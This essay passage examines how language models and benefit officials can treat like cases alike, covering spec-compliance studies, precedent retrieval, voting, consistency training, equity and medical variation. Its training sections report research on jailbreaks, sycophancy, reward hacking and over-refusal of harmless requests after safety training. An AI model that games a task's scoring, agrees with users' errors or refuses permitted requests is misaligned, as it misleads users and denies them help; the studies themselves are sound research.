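The researchers then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In randomly chosen scenarios, all five answers complied 76% of the time and all five failed 1% of the time. In scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed with each other, these figures were 18% and 5%.

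Zhang and colleagues treat scenarios in which all five models failed as a sign of a problem in the specification. If the specification is clear and the answers vary widely, at least one should comply. This is a good way to find passages worth rereading, though all five models could share a fault. The researchers did find principles that contradict each other, and others so loose that very different answers all complied.

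The three judges often disagreed about compliance. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa for all three was 0.42. In the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. So the estimated failure rate depends heavily on how the researchers combine the verdicts. *SpecEval* (2025), another study of compliance with companies' specifications, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was consistently the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest.

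These models are now more than a year old, and the scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary conversations. But even when given the full specification, three capable models interpreted it differently.

### The move towards judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic have put more emphasis on judgment rather than more precise rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version organises its guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. It also drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

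Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes two ways to guide a model, by encouraging it to follow clear rules or by cultivating good judgment. Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that models must be able to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to handle new situations well.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept some rules. OpenAI's document sets firm safety boundaries and explains which instructions take priority when they conflict. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes that many parts of Anthropic's constitution state broad principles, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities, gives examples and imposes hard constraints (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

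He and colleagues tested single sentences from an older list, so their figures don't show how consistent models will be under these documents. Explaining why a principle matters could help models extend it to new cases in the same way, but it could also give them more considerations to weigh differently. The 2025 stress tests give some reason for caution, since OpenAI's models disagreed with each other even though the company had trained them all to follow the same specification.

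Worked examples could reduce this risk if they covered hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way. A benefit office would make the same mistake if it taught "good cause" with a claimant who was in a coma, had received a misleading letter and was two days late. Every official would accept that claim, so the example would not help them decide Claim 2, where they must weigh a hospital stay against a long delay and an earlier warning.

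### Deciding from earlier cases

An office that has decided claims for years already has a stock of hard examples. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to use them that works for both people and language models.

An embedding model first retrieves the past cases whose text is closest to the new case, 15 of them in the main experiments. The decision-maker then reviews them one at a time, selecting a case as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same outcome and rejecting it if a critical fact differs. The new case takes its outcome from the selected precedents. For example, if an official handling Claim 2 selects six of the 15 retrieved claims, and the office accepted all six, it accepts Claim 2 as well.

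Chen and Zhang tested this on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts are, from 1 to 5, as a group of people with certain experiences would. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 members of the Reddit communities and 60 people from a survey platform. Some used past cases and others used the written guidelines for the task. Language models did the same tasks under both conditions. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the community's recorded decision or the group's own ratings.

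| Whose standard | Gain for people, in percentage points | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

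These gains are large, but the past cases and the guidelines differed in content as well as form. The past decisions came from the group whose standard the participants had to match, and they reflected unwritten norms that the guidelines left out. Guidelines written by someone who had studied the same decisions might have closed some of the gap.

The experiment also measured accuracy, not consistency. They are related, because if two moderators each match the same record on 80% of keep-or-remove decisions, they must agree with each other on at least 60%. But Chen and Zhang didn't test whether a model gives the same answer when a case is repeated or reworded.

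Their most interesting result concerns whether precedents should be binding. After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave their own final decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than those of people who had used the guidelines. So the participants' judgments about which cases were alike predicted the group's standard better than their own verdicts did. Showing an official similar claims may therefore achieve little if the official can ignore them.

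AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly, was the exception. There, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines, and the binding method brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's lenient moderation may explain the difference. The language models had no free version for comparison because the precedents wouldn't all fit in one prompt.

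### The comparison with judges

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and AI models do much the same job. Both extend patterns from past material to new situations, and both need something more to choose between extensions that fit equally well. Caputo uses two legal theories to explain what that something might be.

Constitutional AI resembles the theory of Ronald Dworkin, whose ideal judge first finds the interpretations that fit past decisions and then picks the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Similarly, a model learns patterns from large amounts of text, and the constitution's principles help to choose between them. The weakness in both cases is that an outsider can't predict how a particular judge or model will interpret a principle such as justice. Caputo therefore recommends higher-order principles that settle conflicts between the others,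 and decided examples that show what each principle means.

Using past cases resembles what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason, as they often do. One official may accept a hospital patient's late claim out of compassion, while a colleague accepts it because patients can't collect their post. Such agreements are useful in ambiguous domains, where officials may never settle their deeper differences. But they don't show which other cases the decision covers. The reason model could settle Claim 1 only because the office had recorded the hospital stay as its reason.

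Like Westen, Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike in some respect, so analogies need criteria from outside the analogies themselves. Caputo describes one attempt to find such criteria. Researchers at the University of Washington asked legal experts which features of a case mattered to them. A language model then produced variations of the case, for example with users of different ages, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond.

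Caputo objects that the experts' choices narrow the range of meanings before the public is consulted. He would let people choose the principles and have a model generate varied cases to test them. This would bring in more points of view, but the model's cases would determine which differences people consider, and that selection isn't neutral either. An office could ask experts for an initial list and let claimants and officials add to it.

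He also suggests that people combine the two approaches by stating a principle and then deciding sample cases under it. The benefit office would publish the "good cause" standard with a set of decided borderline claims. That seems better than using either alone, because the decided claims make the standard more precise and the standard helps officials see which features of the claims matter.

### When past cases mislead

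Case Law Grounding uses text similarity to find cases, so it can retrieve the wrong ones. Suppose a claimant explains that she missed a letter because her mother was in hospital. The 15 most similar past claims may all come from patients. If the system treats them as precedents, it will apply a reason that doesn't fit her. If it correctly rejects them all, it has no precedents left to use. The most useful precedent might be the claim of a man who missed his deadline while caring for his injured brother at home, but the system could miss it because it doesn't mention a hospital.

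Chen and Zhang examined how much this depends on the number of cases retrieved. When they retrieved very few, sometimes none had the right outcome, so even a perfect choice among them couldn't produce the right answer. Results with only one or three cases were also unpredictable. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some communities, but was still rising at ten in the Games community. An office should therefore retrieve plenty of cases, search by recorded factors as well as by text, and send a claim to an official if no precedent applies.

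Selecting precedents also leaves room for discretion. Chen and Zhang's prompts gave the model the outcome of each past case before it judged whether that case applied. A decision-maker who wants to refuse a claim could mark the earlier refusals as precedents and find some difference between the claim and every case that was accepted. Hiding the outcomes until the precedents have been selected would make this harder.

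The method also treats every stored decision as reliable. It copes fairly well with random errors. If each stored decision has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a system that follows one precedent will be wrong 20% of the time, while one that follows the majority of five will be wrong about 6% of the time. But if officials have always wrongly refused a certain kind of claim, retrieving more of their decisions only supplies more refusals. Chen and Zhang's accuracy test couldn't reveal such a bias, because the answers counted as correct came from the same source as the precedents.

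The number of precedents can also be misleading if the office stores the system's own decisions. Suppose the model receives the first claim like Claim 2 with nothing comparable on file, and refuses it more or less at random. It then refuses the second such claim because it refused the first, and the third because it refused the first two. By the eleventh claim, the file holds ten refusals and no approvals, but nine of those refusals are copies of the first. If the office records which precedents each decision relied on, it can count all ten as one.

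## Reducing variation by repeated runs and by training

Even with a clearer rule and a file of past claims, the model will accept some claims on one run and refuse them on the next. The office can reduce this variation by changing how it runs the model, or by training the model to answer more consistently.

### Fixed settings and smaller questions

The easiest option is to set the temperature to 0 or to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Apart from the rounding effects described earlier, either setting makes the answer repeatable. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of accepting Claim 2. At a temperature of 0 it accepts the claim every time, but the office has no better reason to accept it than before. With a fixed seed, the outcome depends on a number unrelated to the claim.

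Repeatable answers are useful because a refused claimant can't get a different decision by resubmitting the same file, and an auditor can reproduce the decision. But at a temperature of 0, if a small change in wording lowers the probability of acceptance from 51% to 49%, certain acceptance becomes certain refusal.

Switching off sampling by setting the temperature to 0 may also make answers worse. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested several temperatures on a small model that answers questions from retrieved documents. The model's answers to reworded questions agreed slightly more often at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0 (38% against 35%), and more of its answers were correct (52% against 38%). In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models' ratings matched human ratings less well with sampling switched off.

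The office could also split the decision into parts, asking the model how many nights the claimant spent in hospital, how late the claim was and whether the claimant had been warned, then having ordinary software apply a written rule to the answers. This should help, since the models in the 1,000-run legal experiment were much steadier on narrow questions than when applying principles to complex facts. But if two runs give the same answer to each of five questions 97% of the time, independently, all five answers match only 86% of the time. The software also can't decide Claim 2 until someone writes down whether a hospital stay outweighs a warning.

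### Taking a vote

Another option is to run the model an odd number of times and take the majority answer. Suppose it accepts a claim with a probability of 0.7. Two single runs disagree if one accepts and the other refuses, which has a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A vote of five accepts the claim if at least three runs do:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

Two such votes disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.837 × 0.163 = 0.27. The same calculation gives these figures for other claims.

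| Chance of acceptance in one run | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of five disagree | Two votes of fifteen disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 1% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 10% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting therefore works well for claims that were already fairly steady and badly for close calls. At exactly 50%, no number of runs helps.

Taking the majority rating from several runs can also improve accuracy if the model is usually right. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority rating from three runs matched human ratings better than a single run did on average. For two of the models, it did better than the best single run.

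A stricter voting rule can offset a known bias. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models judge each proof three times and passed it only if all three runs did. This raised the scores of two lenient judges, from 0.851 to 0.888 and from 0.810 to 0.849. A third judge, which had not been lenient, did no better than its best single run. But this rule doesn't necessarily make decisions more consistent. If a claim has a 70% chance of acceptance in one run, all three runs accept it only 34% of the time. Two decisions made this way disagree 45% of the time, slightly more often than two single runs.

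### What voting leaves in place

Majority voting makes the model's most common answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right. In the earlier example, the office should accept the claim, but the model accepts it on only 30% of runs. A majority vote over five runs wrongly refuses the claim 84% of the time, and a vote over fifteen runs does so 95% of the time.

Voting can also widen the gap between like cases, even as it makes each claimant's own result more repeatable. The teacher with pneumonia and the driver with a broken hip had claims with the same relevant facts. If the model accepts the teacher's claim on 60% of runs and the driver's on 40%, single runs give them opposite outcomes 52% of the time. This rises to 57% with a majority vote of five runs, 66% with fifteen, and nearly 100% with enough runs.

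Voting helps more when the runs make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors in panels of similar models that judged replies to instructions. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of items. If their errors were independent, a second judge would be wrong on 20% of the items that the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be wrong on 96% of them. Errors were still not independent when a panel mixed models from different families but gave them the same prompt.

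Collecting more verdicts can't correct a judge that consistently favors the wrong side. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model judges with people on 23 pairs of AI systems where people had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the people on 22 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach the human preference on 8 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna on 16, however many verdicts the researchers used. A majority vote of five different judges failed on 3 pairs, which was better than its worst members but worse than its two best.

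The office therefore needs to know why its answers vary before it pays for extra runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends repeated runs for random variation, a random order of presentation for order effects, and several models when the result depends on the model. In the paper's tests, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning still changed 25% of majority outcomes.

### Rewarding answers that match

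Training changes the model itself. Several recent methods use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and software gives each one a reward. The software then works out how each answer compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward can depend on how well the answers agree, so the method can work without an answer key.

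Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied this to a small Llama model that gives advice on jobs and investments. They started from real questions posted on sites such as Reddit and Quora, and paired a version from a man with an otherwise identical version from a woman. The model saw each version in a fresh conversation and wrote three answers to it. The reward was

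R = αH + βF, with α + β = 1

H is the entropy of the answer's text, which serves as a measure of how much information it contains. F is higher when the answers to the two versions have similar entropy. Rewarding F alone would let the model give everyone equally uninformative answers, so rewarding H as well encourages fuller ones.

The gap between the two versions shrank after training, but the evidence is weak. Neither the job questions nor the investment questions had a statistically significant gap before training. Of the 51 individual questions with reported results, three had significant gaps before training and two had them afterwards, and we would expect two or three by chance alone.

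Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two answers say the same thing. "Choose nursing, not engineering" and "Choose engineering, not nursing" contain the same words and letters, so they have the same entropy. A model could give one answer to women and the other to men and still score as perfectly consistent.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* compares the answers more directly. A model writes six rewordings of each question, such as different ways of asking how to close a savings account, and the model in training answers each rewording four times. Each answer gets a reward for the words it shares with answers to the other rewordings. Answers to short factual questions can also get a reward for being correct.

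On a set of trivia questions, rewarding a small model only for agreement between its answers to reworded questions raised its accuracy from 42% to 51.5%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 54%, and rewarding both raised it to 60%. The researchers suggest that rewarding agreement favours correct answers because these tend to recur across rewordings, while invented ones vary. That makes sense for trivia, but there is less reason for optimism about "good cause", where a wrong or arbitrary answer may recur just as reliably.

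### Training on irrelevant cues

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in something the model should ignore. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues added a user's wrong opinion to a multiple-choice question, or wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, a disguise such as role play that gets a model to comply. They recorded the model's answer to the original prompt and trained it to give the same answer to the altered one. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to match those for the original prompt.

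In the benefit office, the clean prompt could be a claimant's file, and the cue could be a line saying that a neighbour expects the office to refuse. The model's own decision on the clean file would be the training target, so nobody would have to write a correct answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more versions of the method and applies the approach to four further threats.

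Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, use a different design that requires an answer key. They add a cue such as "90% of people choose B" to two-option questions. Half of the cues point to the right answer and half to the wrong one, so a model that always follows them is right only half the time. The reward penalises following a wrong cue, but also penalises a wrong answer when the cue is right. The second penalty keeps the model from learning simply to do the opposite of what the cue suggests.

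### Penalising differences between like cases

The methods so far mostly train on different versions of one question. Treating like cases alike also requires comparing different people's cases. One way is to turn the individual fairness condition, which limits how differently a system may treat two people who are close together, into a training penalty:

total loss = decision loss + λ × average of max(0, D(M(x), M(y)) − d(x, y))

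The decision loss measures how wrong the decisions are, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose two claims are 0.05 apart and the model accepts them with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40. The difference of 0.30 exceeds the limit by 0.25, so this pair contributes 0.25 to the average. Unlike a strict condition, the penalty allows a pair to exceed the limit if preventing this would make the decisions much worse.

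If the distances are wrong, the penalty can force bad decisions. Suppose the office should clearly accept one claim and refuse another, but its metric puts them only 0.5 apart. A large enough λ will push the two probabilities to within 0.5 of each other, for example to 75% and 25%, and the first claimant would then lose a quarter of the time.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, train on different cases without a numerical metric. They pair topics they consider politically equivalent, such as socialism and capitalism, and test whether a model treats the same request about each one similarly. In training, a judge model rates how far an answer leans towards a left-wing or right-wing reference answer and gives the highest reward to answers midway between the two. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference answers are lopsided,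 the midpoint will be too.

These are the main results for each trained model.

| Method | Treated as alike | What stays the same | Consistency, before and after | Accuracy or quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhune and colleagues | questions from a man and a woman | the rest of the question | entropy gap: 0.06 to 0.00 for jobs, 0.21 to 0.03 for investments | not measured |
| *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* | rewordings of a trivia question | the correct answer | matching answers: 78% to 91% | correct answers: 56% to 77% |
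| Irpan and colleagues | a harmful request with and without a jailbreak | the underlying request | successful jailbreaks: 68% to 3% | fewer harmless requests answered |
| Wang and colleagues | a question with and without a claimed majority | the question and options | unchanged answers under wrong cues: up 16 points | correct answers under wrong cues: 70% to 83% |
| Phan and colleagues | matching left-wing and right-wing topics | the kind of request | balance score: 21% to 62% | helpfulness score: 52% to 95% |

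The trivia result comes from a model that was trained with both rewards and is larger than the one in the ablation above. None of these experiments tested decisions like those about late claims, and most used small models.

### One bland answer

A model can satisfy a consistency reward by giving everyone the same useless answer. Phan and colleagues found that rewarding balance alone pushed their model towards hedging and refusing. They therefore multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness score, so that an unhelpful answer received no reward however balanced it was. In the benefit office, the useless answer might be to refuse every claim or refer them all to an official.

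Where no answer key exists, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It also recommends watching for answers that share more words but less information. This happened with one of its comparison models, which was fine-tuned on reference answers. The word overlap between that model's answers rose from 14% to 37%, but the share that agreed in substance fell from 53% to 36%, and accuracy fell from 61% to 22%.

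### Ignoring differences that matter

Training a model to ignore jailbreaks can also make it refuse harmless requests. After the output-based training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost all the jailbreaks but answered only 76% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The version trained on activations answered 88% of them but stopped fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the number of harmless requests refused.

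In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. They tested hints such as "I believe the answer is B" on questions that the models got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount.

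Whether this is a fault depends on how informative the hint is. If a claimant's neighbour has no special knowledge, the office should ignore the neighbour's opinion even when it is right. But a doctor's opinion that the claimant was too ill to open letters is evidence, and a model that has learned to discount opinions in general might ignore that too.

The training also generalised poorly to hints in new places. All the training hints came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused.

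Careless rewording can also teach a model to ignore real differences between questions. When a model wrote the rewordings for the group-similarity method without seeing the correct answer, it sometimes changed the question, for example from a person's nationality to their ethnic background. Rewarding identical answers to those two questions would teach the model being trained to treat nationality and ethnic background as the same thing.

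### Entrenching an error

Consistency training copies a model's behaviour on one prompt to others, so it can spread mistakes too. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained faults into models and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Training on activations raised the rate of this fault by 19 percentage points on average. It lowered the rate of reward hacking, which is gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task, by 55 points.

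Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking was fragile because it took many forms, while agreeing with the user was one stable habit that the training reinforced. On average, the increase in agreement almost disappeared in Llama models already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what an office would use.

Irpan and colleagues avoided spreading errors by keeping only prompts where the model's answer to the clean prompt was already safe. The office could do this for claims with a clear right answer, but it would have no way to filter the training targets for close calls. If the model wrongly refuses people who cared for a sick relative, training could extend that refusal to every way of describing such a claim.

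Adding a reward for accuracy helps where an answer key exists. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) adds one for questions about images, because agreement alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Testing for too much uniformity

After this kind of training, the office should test the system with pairs that should match and with contrast pairs like those in the noise audit. Some of the contrast pairs should differ by only a few words. For example, the officials might agree that the office should refuse a late claim from someone who was ill at home and has no other excuse on file, but accept it with medical evidence.

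| Change to the file | Outcome should | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Add "My neighbour thinks you should accept this" | stay the same | following an irrelevant cue |
| Move that sentence to the end, or attribute it to a cousin | stay the same | resisting only the cues used in training |
| Add a doctor's letter saying the claimant was too ill to open post | change to acceptance | ignoring evidence that resembles a cue |
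| Add "I was not in hospital", then remove the "not" and add "for 30 nights" | change to acceptance | giving one answer to similar texts |

The office should record the correct outcome for each claim, not just whether the two outcomes should match. Otherwise a system that got every claim backwards would pass. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend testing right and wrong cues on the same questions, and putting cues in positions where they didn't appear during training.

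The office should also report results separately for pairs that should get the same outcome and pairs that should get different outcomes. Suppose that training raises the system's accuracy on the first kind from 80% to 97% but lowers it on the second from 95% to 75%. If 90% of the test pairs are of the first kind, the overall score rises from 81.5% to 94.8%, even though the system now misses a decisive difference five times as often.

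The test needs enough pairs of cases that should be judged differently to reveal a rare failure. If the trained system wrongly treats 5% of such pairs alike, a test with 60 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. None of the test files should appear in the training data, and the office should run the whole set before and after training.

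## When similar cases may be decided differently

Contrast pairs test for differences that officials have already agreed on. Real claims also contain differences nobody has considered, and the office has to decide which of them justify a different outcome.

### Differences the rule's author did not foresee

In Book 5 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that even a good law sometimes gives the wrong result, because it has to be written in general terms and no general terms are right for every case. When that happens, he says, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had known about the case. Aristotle calls this equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

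Suppose the office excuses late claimants who "were in hospital". The health service later starts treating seriously ill people at home, with nurses visiting twice a day. A claimant who spent 40 days on this programme was as ill as a hospital patient and just as unable to deal with post. The rule's author can't have meant to exclude home patients, because there weren't any when the rule was written. Doctors depart from guidelines in a similar way when a patient has a medical reason to avoid the recommended drug.

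Anyone who dislikes a rule's result can say that the lawmaker didn't foresee the case. In *Equality and Justice*, the law professor Carissa Byrne Hessick quotes Stephen Breyer, the main author of the US federal sentencing guidelines, who wrote that "the number of possible relevant distinctions is endless". No rule can therefore list them all, and a judge who wants to find a difference between two cases always can.

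Equity is safer if the office treats each exception as a correction to the rule. If it excuses one home patient, it should excuse the next one too. The maxim still holds, because the office has decided that home patients and hospital patients are alike. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any exception, so the office could let its system point out unforeseen differences but let only an official add them to the list of factors.

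### What the affected person wants

Two patients with the same illness may also get different treatment because they want different things. People with stable angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion, can take drugs and change their habits, or have a stent or surgery. The procedures carry a short-term risk of stroke, heart attack and death. One patient may accept that risk and another refuse it, and a doctor who respects both choices isn't inconsistent.

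*Associations between utilization rates and patients' health* describes how John Wennberg, a pioneer of research on regional differences in medicine, divided care into three kinds.

| Kind of care | Example | What should decide how many people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: the benefits far outweigh the risks | childhood vaccination | medical need |
| Preference-sensitive: there are two or more accepted options | drugs or a stent for stable angina | informed patients' choices |
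| Supply-sensitive: use depends on local capacity | days in hospital where beds are plentiful | medical need, but capacity often decides |

Wennberg accepted differences in care between regions only if local illnesses or patients' preferences could explain them. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* gives his example of women who prefer to give birth at home or in a clinic. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* explains that effective care should usually reach close to 100% of the target population, so a low rate is a fault.

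Differences in medical treatment between regions are often too large for patients' preferences to explain. HealthLeaders Media reports that Medicare patients in Elyria, Ohio, were ten times as likely as those in Honolulu to have a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery. Patients in McAllen, Texas, were four times as likely to have bypass surgery as those in Pueblo, Colorado. The Dartmouth Atlas, a project that maps such differences across 306 US regions, concludes in *Improving Patient Decision-Making in Health Care* (2012) that for many conditions treatment depends more on the doctor's recommendation than on the patient's preferences.

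An older example from England supports this. According to the Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care*, the number of children in the Hornsey school district who had their tonsils out fell by a factor of ten within a year of a new health officer's arrival. Neither the condition of the children's throats nor their parents' wishes can have changed that much in a year. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* concludes more generally that large differences between similar populations need investigation even when the care is preference-sensitive.

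Doctors can find out what patients want by using decision aids, which are leaflets or videos that set out the options with their risks and benefits. *Understanding of regional variation in the use of surgery* calls wider use of them essential for reducing variation in this kind of care. After Group Health, a health system in Washington State, introduced decision aids for patients with hip or knee arthritis, its surgeons did 26% fewer hip replacements and 38% fewer knee replacements over six months (Arterburn and colleagues, 2012). This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed. But if the aids did cause the drop, many patients had been having operations they wouldn't have chosen with better information.

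Claimants' preferences do little to justify different outcomes for late claims, because every claimant wants the office to accept their claim. Preferences matter more for procedure, such as whether a claimant would rather explain the delay by phone or in writing.

### Disagreement as information

Kappa and similar statistics count disagreement between raters as a defect. Developers who train AI on human labels often keep the majority label for each item and discard the rest. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that this loses useful information, because disagreement can reveal that an item is ambiguous or that the categories are poorly defined.

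Decisions may also differ because different groups of people have different standards. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a comment. A developer then chooses the make-up of a "jury", for example by including more people from the group the comment is about, and the system combines the jurors' predicted verdicts. When the researchers asked practitioners to compose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. A majority label would have hidden that the result depended on whom the developer asked.

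*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to language models and describes three ways for a model to reflect a population that disagrees. The model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular point of view on request, or give each answer as often as people in the population would.

All three could work for advice or conversation, but they cause problems when the model has to make a binding decision. A claimant who asks for back payments can't use a survey of reasonable opinions. If 60% of officials would accept Claim 2, a model that copied this distribution would accept 60% of such claims and refuse the rest, treating like cases differently by design. A model that adopts one point of view avoids this, but somebody has to choose which one.

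Reasonable disagreement is a good argument for changing how an office sets its standard, but not for giving two claimants with the same facts different results. The office could find the claims that divide its officials, ask claimants as well as officials how to decide them, and publish the answer. Two regions might still adopt different standards after consulting their residents, as Marmor's argument about local preferences allows.

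### Mercy and individual punishment

Hessick's essay is a reply to the late Dan Markel, a law professor who thought that offenders should get similar punishments if they had committed similar crimes and were alike in all relevant respects. Markel opposed mercy for this reason, arguing that if everyone is entitled to the same liberties, it is hard to justify letting only some offenders off lightly. He considered it justice rather than mercy for a judge to reduce a sentence because the crime was less serious than it looked or the offender was less to blame.

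Hessick objects that a criminal sentence depends on many facts, which rarely recur in the same combination. Rules written in advance must omit some of these facts, so some offenders will be punished more than they deserve and others less. She cites the legal scholar Russell Covey, who holds that any gain in uniformity reduces proportionality, the fit between the punishment and the crime. Markel was a retributivist, someone who thinks punishment should match what the offender deserves, and Hessick argues that retributivists especially should put proportionality first.

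She also denies that discretion amounts to chance. A judge who flips a coin isn't exercising discretion, because discretion means choosing by judgment and principle. She agrees with Markel that American judges should have had to give reasons and face review on appeal. Other countries that left sentencing to judges did require both, and their appeal courts gradually worked out which facts should count and sometimes suggested sentencing ranges. Sentences there still vary from judge to judge, but less than they otherwise would.

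Her argument is convincing about differences between offenders, but it doesn't justify differences between judges. In the 1974 experiment, judges gave the same extortionist sentences ranging from 3 to 20 years, and no fact about the offender can explain that range. The experiment also suggests that Covey's trade-off between uniformity and proportionality doesn't always hold. If only a few of those sentences were proportionate, bringing the others closer to those few would have improved both.

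Mercy in Markel's sense is harder to defend. Suppose a judge halves a robber's sentence because the robber is dying. If the illness is a good reason, the next dying robber should get the same reduction, and terminal illness becomes part of the standard. If the judge wouldn't reduce the next dying robber's sentence, the first reduction was a gift. Private people may give gifts to whomever they like, but a judge imposes punishment on everyone's behalf, and the second robber can fairly ask why his sentence wasn't reduced too.

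### One system that refuses the same people everywhere

Some writers think that uniform decisions can also do harm. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, doesn't usually wrong them, because they can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same hiring software, and it has learned to reject people for such a reason, those people will be rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman think that shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification, and that an arbitrary reason isn't enough.

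Suppose 1,000 people each apply for housing, disability and unemployment benefits, and are entitled to all three. A different office handles each benefit, and each office wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants. If the offices make independent errors, about one person will be refused all three benefits. If they share one system that makes the same errors each time, 100 people will. There are 300 wrongful refusals either way, but in the second case they all fall on the same 100 people.

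*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this reasoning fails for jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The candidate the first firm ranks second may well get the next job. Sharing an algorithm changes who the ten are, and might make discrimination easier to detect because there is only one ranking to examine. It could exclude a whole social group if the algorithm ranks that group last, but separate algorithms can also leave a whole group without jobs, even if none of them ranks it last.

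This is a good reply for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a certain score, separate algorithms would give people a better chance of at least one job. Benefits normally work like that, because an office can accept one eligible claimant without refusing another. Creel and Hellman's worry therefore applies more directly to benefits than to hiring.

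Using different models may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

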